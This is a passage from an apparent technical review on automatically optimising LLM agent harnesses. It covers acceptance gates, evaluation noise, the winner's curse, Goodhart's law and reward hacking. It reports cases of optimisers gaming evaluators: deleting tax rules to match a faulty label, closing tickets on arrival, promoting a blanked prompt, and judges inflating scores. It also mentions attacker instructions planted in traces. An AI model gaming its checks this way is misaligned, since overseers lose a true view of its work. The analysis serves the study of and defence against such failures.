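A coded check also enforces only the condition written into it. Every Django run with the gated harness and Gemini 3.8 Flash satisfied the rule against unverified exits, but the agent solved only 8 of the 20 tasks. In the refund shop, a check of the payment record could confirm that the customer had received the money, but not that the shop's policy allowed the refund.

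## Testing an edit before keeping it

Models predict the effects of their own harness edits with roughly chance accuracy, so an optimiser has to run the edited agent and compare its score with the original agent's. But an agent's score on the same tasks can vary between runs, and the simplest acceptance gates often fail to distinguish an improvement from a lucky run.

### The acceptance rule in Self-Harness

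Zhang and colleagues split their tasks into two groups. The proposer reads traces from the held-in tasks and never sees traces from the held-out tasks. The system scores the current harness and each edited version on both groups. If Δ<sub>in</sub> and Δ<sub>ho</sub> are the changes in the number of passes, it accepts an edit when

$$
\Delta_{\text{in}}\ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}}\ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}},\Delta_{\text{ho}})>0 .
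$$

The system keeps an edit only if it raises the score on the held-in tasks, the held-out tasks, or both, and lowers neither. An edit that gains ten passes on the held-in tasks but loses one on the held-out tasks is rejected. The agent attempts each task twice, and each score counts the passes across both attempts. If several compatible edits qualify in one round, the system merges them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the loop with three models on three benchmarks: terminal tasks, software repair and simulated apps.

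| Benchmark | Model | Held-in pass rate | Held-out pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
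| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Both scores rose in all nine cases, but some of the gains are based on very few runs. The percentages for MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench imply 21 held-out tasks, so its 21-point gain means it passed 26 of 42 attempts, up from 17. GLM-5's held-out gain on SWE-bench was one extra pass in 66 attempts. Its gain on AppWorld was 66 extra passes in 180 attempts, which is far too many to be luck.

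The rule itself also makes rising scores likely. It discards every edit whose measured held-out score falls, so the final harness would tend to score better on those tasks even if no edit had any real effect. The proposer cannot memorise the held-out tasks, but their scores still decide which edits survive, so the final score will tend to overstate how well the harness would do on new tasks.

*VERSE* (2026) also warns that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy when the same validation tasks guide later edits and select the final harness. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which compares models as harness optimisers, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search in 115 of 162 runs. Harder test tasks may explain some of those drops.

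### How often a useless edit passes

Agents vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes the model's output least random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, 11.5% of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in another with the same setup.

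Results on short tasks can be much more stable. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* that only 0.7% to 2.7% of results ever changed across repeated runs of function-calling tests, which require a model to produce a correct tool call. A long run has many more points at which a small difference can change what the agent does next.

The effect on Self-Harness's rule is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each group has 50 tasks, the agent runs once on each, and every run has an independent 50% chance of passing. An edit that does nothing leaves that chance unchanged. The old and new harnesses then tie on a given group about 8% of the time, and the new one does at least as well about 54% of the time. The edit passes if it does at least as well on both groups, unless both are ties:

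$$
0.540^2-0.080^2\approx 0.285 .
$$

A useless edit therefore gets through about 28% of the time. An optimiser that tried ten of them would keep nearly three on average.

Repeating the runs barely changes how often a useless edit passes the test. With four runs per task, it still passes about 27% of the time, because the rule depends only on whether the score went up or down, and a useless edit is about equally likely to raise or lower it. Repeated runs help much more with edits that have a real effect. An edit that lowers the true pass rate from 50% to 45% passes the test about 11% of the time with one run per task and 3% with four. An edit that raises it from 50% to 55% passes the test 52% of the time with one run and 73% with four.

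Scores are noisiest when every task is a coin toss. If only 11.5% of tasks change outcome between runs, as in *WatchPoint*, scores vary less, but a useless edit passes slightly more often, at about 31%, because ties become more common and the rule allows a tie on one group. More precise measurement won't stop useless edits from passing if the rule accepts a gain of any size.

### The best of ten candidates

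Optimisers often write several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which adds a second kind of error. In the coin-toss example, the standard deviation of one score is

$$
\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 7.1\text{ percentage points}.
$$

The highest of ten scores drawn from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten useless edits will therefore appear about 11 points better than it is. Running each task four times halves the overstatement to about 5.4 points. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*, because the top scorer probably owes part of its score to luck.

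*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) remeasured three harnesses that had been accepted in a real search with only two candidates per round. They had scored 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3% when the gate selected them, but scored 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5% when measured again.

An inflated score can also block later improvements. In another of the paper's searches, one harness scored so high by luck that the gate rejected the next eight candidates, although the differences in score were all within the noise. The researchers now remeasure each accepted harness before comparing the next candidate with it.

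A final test set addresses the overstatement in the reported result. After the search ends, the developers run the original and final harnesses on tasks that played no part in writing, accepting or choosing edits. On average, the best of ten useless edits will show no gain on these tasks. The estimate can still be rough, because two scores on 50 tasks typically differ by 10 points when the agent passes each task half the time. If the developers resume the search because they dislike the result, the test tasks have started to influence which edits are kept.

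More tasks and more runs remove only random error, so they cannot correct an evaluator that counts the wrong thing.

### Stricter gates

*PACE* (2026) compared a greedy gate, which accepts any measured improvement, with several gates that require statistical evidence. The greedy gate accepted an average of 13.3 to 20.7 edits per search. When the researchers checked those edits with the models' randomness turned off, 72% to 100% were not improvements. Every statistical gate accepted fewer than one edit per search.

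The useless edits cut the true accuracy of the smallest agent, which has 0.5 billion parameters, by 4.9 points, but caused no net loss in an agent with 3 billion parameters. The paper's own gate prevented damage in this experiment but did not raise accuracy above its starting level.

A statistical gate can get more out of each run by comparing the harnesses task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better, so the test counts only the tasks on which they differ. Suppose three edits to the refund agent each gain six tickets overall:

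| Edit | Tickets fixed | Tickets broken | Chance of a result this good if the edit does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 1.6% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5.5% |
| C | 12 | 6 | 11.9% |

The last column is the chance of getting at least as many heads as there are fixed tickets when tossing a fair coin once for each changed ticket. A gate with a 5% threshold would accept only edit A. *SAGE* (2026) uses a version of this test that can give a broken task more weight than a fixed one. It also caps the number of tasks an edit may break. Both features would suit the refund shop, because customers who used to get refunds would notice if they stopped getting them.

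PACE's test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half of what it has on each task where the old and new harnesses get different results. It gains the stake if the new harness wins and loses it otherwise. At a 5% threshold, the gate accepts the edit once its money reaches 20 units, and eight wins in a row from the start are enough to get there. It can check the total after every task and stop early without raising the risk of a false acceptance above 5%.

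*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that these guarantees apply to one candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh tasks. If an optimiser picks the best of ten edits and then applies the test to the same scores it used to pick the winner, the 5% no longer holds. One alternative in the paper is to choose the winner on half the tasks and accept it only if it also beats the current harness on the other half, which keeps the inflated score out of the final decision. A useless edit would still pass the second half a little under half the time, so this check works best with a margin or a significance test. Another alternative uses past searches to estimate how much edits usually help and adjusts each measured gain towards that figure. A measured gain of 10 points would be adjusted downwards if previous edits rarely gained more than one.

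Strict gates require many runs because real gains are often small. Based on repeated runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task. Few loops could run that many trials for every candidate. A loop can use less compute by discarding clear failures after a small test and saving the repeated runs for the finalists.

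Some checks need no statistics. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* requires evidence that an edit's code ran at least once during the evaluation, since code that never ran cannot have caused a gain. This rule could reject a guard against a rare but serious failure, such as paying a customer twice, if that failure doesn't occur during the evaluation. Shah and Kathrotia suggest checking that the code runs on the failures it targets, and deliberately causing the fault to test it.

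### How RRSI limits overfitting

RRSI, the method from Xia and colleagues that tries to make harness edits carry over to other tasks, begins by measuring the noise. It runs the unchanged harness repeatedly and estimates how far the score moves by chance, an amount it calls δ. If *S*\* is the best score so far, a new harness *h*′ must satisfy

$$
\hat S(h')\ge S^*-\delta .
$$

Without this floor, a search could accept a series of small losses, each of which looks like noise, and end up with a harness far worse than the best one it found. If an edit gains more than δ, the system also limits how many extra tokens the edit may use, with a higher limit for larger gains.

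Before scoring a candidate, RRSI has a model read the edit and reject it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Candidates may combine several changes early in the search but fewer later, which makes it easier to see which change produced a gain. RRSI also marks components for deletion if they have not helped for several rounds.

Xia and colleagues ran the search on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both agent and proposer. The table shows scores on those tasks, on 40 new tasks from the same benchmark, and on three other benchmarks of professional work. AHE and TTHE are two other harness optimisers.

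| Method | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained the least on the search tasks and the most on the other benchmarks. This difference did not show up on the new legal tasks, where every method improved by roughly two points and RRSI only tied with Meta-Harness. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can show that a harness has not memorised individual tasks, but they may not reveal behaviour tailored to the benchmark as a whole.

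Model judges grade several of these benchmarks, so a harness might raise scores by making the agent write in a style the judges rate highly. The researchers therefore also tested engineering design, where simulators grade the results. A harness developed on one set of design problems raised the score on a different benchmark by 4.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the score rose 1.8 points, from 82.0% to 83.8%, which is smaller than the usual difference between single runs.

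Part of RRSI's improvement may come from using more tokens. The final harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the original. The unrestricted version used 3.80 million and did worse on the other benchmarks, so extra tokens alone do not explain the result. But none of these comparisons shows how the original harness would have done with the same token budget.

### Spending the same compute on repeated attempts

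*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. Each method was allowed five rounds or attempts per task. "Parallel attempts" are five separate tries with the original harness, and in "successive attempts" each try builds on the last. "Shared harness edits" use AHE to improve one harness for all tasks, and "per-task edits" adapt the harness to each task separately. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved by the final answer.

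| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Successive attempts | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Shared harness edits | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Per-task edits | 71.8 | 75.5 |

In the left column, the agent had to choose its own final answer, and parallel attempts did best. In the right column, every method could use the benchmark's tests, which gives repeated attempts a large advantage because the agent can submit any answer that passes, while the shared harness gets only one try. Counting any success in five attempts raised the shared harness's score to 79.0%, still below 82.0%.

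A company pays for a harness edit once and can use it for years, but it pays for repeated attempts on every new task. The fairest test of a harness is therefore how well it does on new tasks. Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks to develop the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the edits. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one stayed the same.

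This is evidence against large gains from that optimiser, but it does not rule out small ones. Because versions were compared on only 10 tasks, luck probably had a large effect on which harness won. The models were also strong enough to solve most tasks with just a command line. ModularRSI did improve results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after a search on separate practice tasks.

In some settings, retrying doesn't help at all. In Shah and Kathrotia's bug-fixing experiment, the agent solved no more tasks in three attempts with the original harness than in one, but it solved many more with the gated edits. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but every attempt will fail if the harness makes success impossible. If the refund agent retried the kettle ticket, it might eventually include the item number by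 luck, but it never could if the tool had no field for it.

Wang and colleagues found a much stronger case for harness edits in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, and agents score higher by solving levels in fewer actions. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, letting the agent edit its harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and marking routes. On five longer strategy and simulation games, the two models tested made smaller gains over successive attempts, of 13.3% and 8.5%. The agents adapted each harness to one game, so the results do not show that the edits would help with other games.

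### Which agents and edits benefit

A harness edit also has to suit the model that will use it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied writing updates and using them separately, with seven models writing updates and six using them. The agent received its score on each task before the system learned from that task, so no lesson could help on the task it came from.

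On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were largest for models of middling ability:

| Agent's model | Original pass rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Each gain is the best result from three update writers, and picking the best probably inflates all the gains a little. The pattern also varied between benchmarks. On SkillsBench, which tests agents on tasks that call for reusable procedures, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, 15.1 points.

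Qwen3-32B, the weakest model, often failed to use the new material. On SkillsBench, it loaded a stored procedure in only 25% of its runs, and a model judge found that it followed the procedure in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of runs and followed it in 76% of those. Qwen3-32B also drifted from the instructions as the task went on. A correct written lesson may not help such a model, which is another reason to put important checks in code.

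Which model wrote the updates mattered much less. The best and worst models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and a 9-billion-parameter model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. These updates were mostly written procedures, prompts and memories. The choice of model seems to matter more when the edits are code that overrides the agent, since some models' patches lowered the agent's score in the Harness-R1 experiments.

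In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a prompt that produces the gain. They used ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and divided the agent's prompt into its role, strategy, format rules and control rules. Only the control rules, such as not repeating an action that had no effect and opening a closed container before taking something out, made a significant difference by themselves. On 134 new tasks, they fixed 22 failures and caused 6 new ones, raising the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1%.

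Optimising all four parts together gave a success rate of 65.7%. The researchers had split a budget of 64 runs equally between the parts, and 16 runs were too few for the optimiser to accept any change. The final prompt was identical to the original, so its apparent gain of 1.5 points was noise. When the researchers spent all 64 runs on the control rules, the success rate was 72.4%, lower than the 76.1% they had reached with 32. The direction of the effect looks reliable, but its size does not. On WebShop, an online shopping simulation, even a search devoted to the control rules produced no change worth keeping.

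### Choosing edits without a validation set

All these gates need an evaluator that can score the agent's work. Many companies have thousands of old traces but no record of which answers were right. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, propose Retrospective Harness Optimization, or RHO, which uses the agent's own preferences instead:

1. A model reads the past traces, rates the difficulty of each task and describes what made it hard. The system picks ten tasks that are both difficult and varied.
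2. The agent attempts each task three more times with the current harness.
3. The agent looks for mistakes within each attempt, such as stopping too early, and for important disagreements between attempts. It turns these into instructions for improving the harness.
4. The agent writes three candidate harnesses from those instructions and runs each one on the ten tasks.
5. For each task, the agent compares the new trace with one from the original harness and scores its preference. The system adopts the candidate with the highest average score, provided it is above zero.

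If *T* is the set of ten tasks, *τ<sub>t</sub>*<sup>(0)</sup> the trace from the original harness on task *t*, and *τ<sub>t</sub>*<sup>(*j*)</sup> the trace from candidate *j*, the candidate's score is

$$
S_j=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\operatorname{rank}\!\left(t,\tau_t^{(j)},\tau_t^{(0)}\right).
$$

Pan and colleagues tested RHO with OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5.5. RHO did not use the correct answers to the test tasks, though they were available. One round raised the pass rate from 59% to 78% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, from 71% to 76% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 29% to 37% on GAIA-2. Meta-Harness, which used correct answers to score its candidates, reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten. The ten rounds took about three times as many agent calls as RHO.

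The agent's preferences were less useful for choosing between candidates. On SWE-Bench Pro, the chosen candidate scored 78%, but the three candidates averaged 79%, so a random pick would have done slightly better on average. The chosen candidates beat the average by two points on Terminal-Bench 2 and three on GAIA-2. RHO avoided the worst candidate on all three benchmarks, but random choice would also do that about 30% of the time.

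Most of the benefit seems to come from the diagnosis. When the proposer received raw traces without a diagnosis, the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 60%, barely above the original. Looking for disagreements between attempts was especially valuable on this benchmark, where the rate fell to 56% without that step.

Self-judgement worked less well in the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, where harness edits made without the tests lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. Their method always used the latest harness, whereas RHO compares several candidates and can keep the original. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) also relies on comparing successive versions, and it keeps the whole history of preferences so that one mistaken comparison has less influence on the next edit.

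None of these methods can check whether the agent's preferences are correct. If the refund agent misreads an error message as a delayed payment, it may make the same false promise in all three attempts. Looking for disagreements between the attempts would then not reveal the mistake, and the agent might prefer whichever harness produced the most polite wording. Pan and colleagues could measure the real effect because they had correct answers for the test tasks. A company without such answers would not know whether its update had helped, so it would be wise to have people grade at least a small sample.

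RHO also has to rerun old tasks, which is safe only if the environment can be reset. The refund shop would need a simulated payment system, or each new attempt could send a customer real money. Old traces may also contain instructions planted by an attacker, and an update based on them could make the attack permanent. Pan and colleagues recommend full audit logs, human approval for sensitive edits, and separate safety checks before an updated harness handles high-stakes work.

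## Why selecting on a score magnifies its errors

Even a perfectly precise score can mislead an optimiser, because the evaluator may give the same wrong answer every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a case in a system that reviewed contracts. A data-loading bug had labelled some faulty clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the evaluator counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt so that its output would match the label. The agent's score rose even though its work got worse, and repeating the test would have produced the same verdict.

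A faulty evaluator used once produces one wrong score. An optimiser makes the fault matter more because it searches for edits that score well, and an edit can do that by exploiting the fault.

When an evaluator overrates some edits more than others, selection favours the overrated ones. If a judge instead gives every answer one point too many, the error is harmless because the ranking of the edits stays the same, as Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

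### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

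*Regressional Goodhart* is the winner's curse in a more general form: a high score usually reflects both real quality and favourable noise. Suppose the refund shop compares edits by customer ratings, which also depend on how polite the courier was. The edit with the highest ratings probably had better couriers than average. If the score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z* with an average of zero, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an edit that scores *s* is

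$$
\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)},
$$

where *μ* is the average quality. If quality and noise vary equally, an edit that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact metric, but more data can reduce it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured it in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score overstated accuracy by an extra 13.6 points in loops with 16 tasks and 1.7 points in loops with 256.

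*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its usual relationship with quality no longer holds. In the shop's old records, customers whose tickets took an hour may have been happier than those whose tickets took a day. But an edit that makes the agent close every ticket within ten seconds would leave no time to check the order. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the change in the relationship can be sharp and hard to anticipate.

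*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the optimiser changes the metric without changing what normally causes it. Customers who receive good service often send thank-you messages, so the shop might count these to measure service. An edit that makes the agent ask every customer for a thank-you message would raise the count without improving the service.

*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when someone with different goals manipulates the metric. In the classic example, which may be a legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. If the shop paid a contractor according to the agent's pass rate, the contractor could fill the test set with easy tickets.

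More test runs would average out the differences between couriers, but they would not correct the errors from the ten-second tickets, the requested thank-yous or the contractor's easy tickets.

Regressional Goodhart also has a milder effect than the other variants. Selected candidates tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but in the formula above, a higher score still always means higher expected quality. This depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large scoring errors are more common than very large differences in quality, quality can fall as the score rises among the top candidates, because the highest scores then come mostly from the largest errors.

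### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a score could mislead an optimiser. They wrote the definition for policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a fixed model inside a harness acts as such a rule. Let *Q*(*h*) be the true expected quality of the agent with harness *h*, and *S*(*h*) its expected score. Let *H* be the set of harnesses under consideration. The score is *hackable* on *H* if there are two harnesses *h* and *h*′ in *H* for which

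$$
S(h')>S(h)\quad\text{and}\quad Q(h')<Q(h).
$$

In other words, switching from *h* to *h*′ raises the score but lowers the quality. If no such pair exists, the score is unhackable, and raising it never makes the agent worse.

An incomplete score can still be unhackable. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher-scoring result may be no better than a lower-scoring one, but it is never worse. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is the better result.

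Few scores meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can slightly change the probability of any action, an unhackable score must either rank all behaviours exactly as true quality does or rate them all equally. If the set of possible behaviours is finite, an unhackable score exists between these extremes, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified.

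Harness optimisation resembles the finite case, because a text of limited length has only finitely many versions. The theorem guarantees that a suitable score exists, but the shop would need to know the true quality of every harness to check that it had found one.

The definition is also strict, because one harmful pair makes a score hackable even if no optimiser would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition. It considers only scores that track quality under ordinary behaviour, and counts optimising them as reward hacking only if true quality ends up below that of a chosen base policy. For the shop, the natural base policy is the harness it had before the search began.

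### Picking the best of *k* edits

An invented model shows how the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the proposer draws edits at random from a large pool, and the evaluator has no random error:

| Kind of edit | Share of the pool | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 10% | +3 | +3 |
| Exploit | 5% | +8 | −2 |
| No effect | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The optimiser tests *k* edits and keeps the one with the highest score. One edit might be a real fix, such as adding the item number to the refund tool's description. If the shop scores the agent by closed tickets, another edit might exploit the metric by closing every ticket on arrival.

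With ten candidates, an exploit wins whenever there is at least one among them. The chance of drawing none is 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.599, so an exploit wins with probability 0.401. A real fix wins if the ten include a fix but no exploit. The chance of drawing neither is 0.85<sup>10</sup> = 0.197, so a fix wins with probability 0.599 − 0.197 = 0.402. The expected change in quality is therefore

$$
3\times 0.402-2\times 0.401\approx +0.40 .
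$$

For any *k*, it is

$$
3\,(0.95^k-0.85^k)-2\,(1-0.95^k).
$$

| Candidates (*k*) | A real fix wins | An exploit wins | Expected change in score | Expected change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | +0.7 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 33% | 23% | +2.8 | +0.54 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | +4.4 | +0.40 |
| 20 | 32% | 64% | +6.1 | −0.32 |
| 50 | 8% | 92% | +7.6 | −1.62 |

The first few extra candidates help because they make the optimiser more likely to find a real fix. Expected quality peaks at six candidates and turns negative at 16, as exploits increasingly outscore the fixes. The expected score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the agent was steadily improving.

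The decline depends on the assumptions that the pool contains exploits and that they outscore real fixes. The size of their lead doesn't matter. Expected quality would be the same if exploits scored +3.1, because they would still score highest. Random error doesn't cause the decline either. A score so noisy that selection was random would give an expected gain of 0.20 for any *k*, more than the precise score gives with 20 candidates.

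Real loops make many such choices. Ten rounds of five candidates would raise expected quality by 5.4 points if the effects were additive and the pool never changed, while one round of 50 candidates would lower it by 1.62 points. After the ten rounds, however, there would be a 92% chance that the harness contained at least one exploit.

Real fixes would also become rarer in the pool, because each one leaves one fewer fault to repair. If fixes fell to 2% of the pool and exploits stayed at 5%, a round of five candidates would lower expected quality by 0.22. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* offers some evidence that good edits become scarcer. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the current version. The paper did not count exploits, so it supports only the claim that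 good edits become scarcer.

### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers first measured this rise and fall in detail with reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then generated *n* answers to each prompt, picked the one that a smaller model scored highest, and checked its score from the large model.

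As *n* increased, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the large model's score, measured relative to its starting value, with

$$
R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}} .
$$

*d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The constant *α* sets the initial benefit of selection, and *β* sets the damage from selecting harder. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*. Because *d* depends on the logarithm of *n*, it grows slowly, from 2.4 at 1,000 answers to 3.2 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

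Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favours answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also produced a rise and then a fall, though a different formula describes the curve.

The curve can take other shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the *hacking threshold*. In the refund model, the threshold is six candidates. Finding it requires an independent measure of quality, because the score doesn't show where it is.

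How true quality changes as selection gets stronger depends on which behaviour the evaluator overrates. Wahi calculated this for a model with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. When the evaluator overrated rare, poor outputs, quality rose to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. When it overrated the most common output, which was also the worst, quality fell from the start. The second case would apply to the refund agent if the evaluator rewarded a mistake the agent already makes often.

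The problem persists in newer work. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), quality again rose and then fell when researchers picked the highest-scoring answer, but it kept improving when they lowered the scores of unusual answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained a model against them. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will remain when answers are optimised for its score.

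These experiments selected answers or updated weights rather than editing a harness, so they cannot show how many harness edits are too many. A harness loop usually tests far fewer candidates than Gao and colleagues did. But an overrated edit affects every later task until someone removes it, not just one task as an overrated answer does.

### Reward hacking within a conversation

A model can also drift towards an evaluator's errors while revising a single piece of work, even if its weights and harness don't change. This is called in-context reward hacking. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay and gave feedback, another rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators also rated the essays using the same scoring guide.

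With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. When a copy of the judge saw each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The inflation therefore seems to have come from the shared conversation rather than from a general weakness of model judges.

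When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was no longer statistically significant. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be today.

A harness can contain the same arrangement. If the refund agent drafts a reply, has a copy of itself score it and revises until the score is high enough, the final reply may be one that only the copy would rate highly.

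### Why no intent to cheat is needed

In the refund model, the proposer draws edits at random and the optimiser compares their scores. Neither step requires knowledge of the evaluator's fault, yet with 50 candidates the optimiser selects an exploit 92% of the time.

Wahi saw something similar in an early prototype. The optimiser was meant to edit the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5 so that its ratings moved closer to human ones. One edit replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then produced no usable ratings, and the evaluation code silently filled in a 3 for each one. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the model's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the broken prompt.

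In the model, a proposer's intent can still change the share of exploits in the pool. A proposer that understands the evaluator may find exploits more often than random search would, and one that declines to write them will produce fewer.

### When the argument fails

Changing one assumption at a time shows when selection is safer:

| Version of the model | Expected change in quality, *k* = 10 | Expected change in quality, *k* = 50 |
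|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.40 | −1.62 |
| Exploits leave quality unchanged | +1.21 | +0.23 |
| Exploits score +2, less than a real fix | +1.65 | +2.97 |
| A gate catches 90% of exploits | +1.77 | +1.88 |
| No exploits | +1.95 | +2.98 |

Even exploits that do no direct harm are costly, because they win places that real fixes would have taken.

If real fixes score higher than exploits, testing more candidates helps, because the optimiser selects a real fix whenever it finds one. This might be true for a shop that scores its agent by correct payments, as long as the agent cannot alter the payment records.

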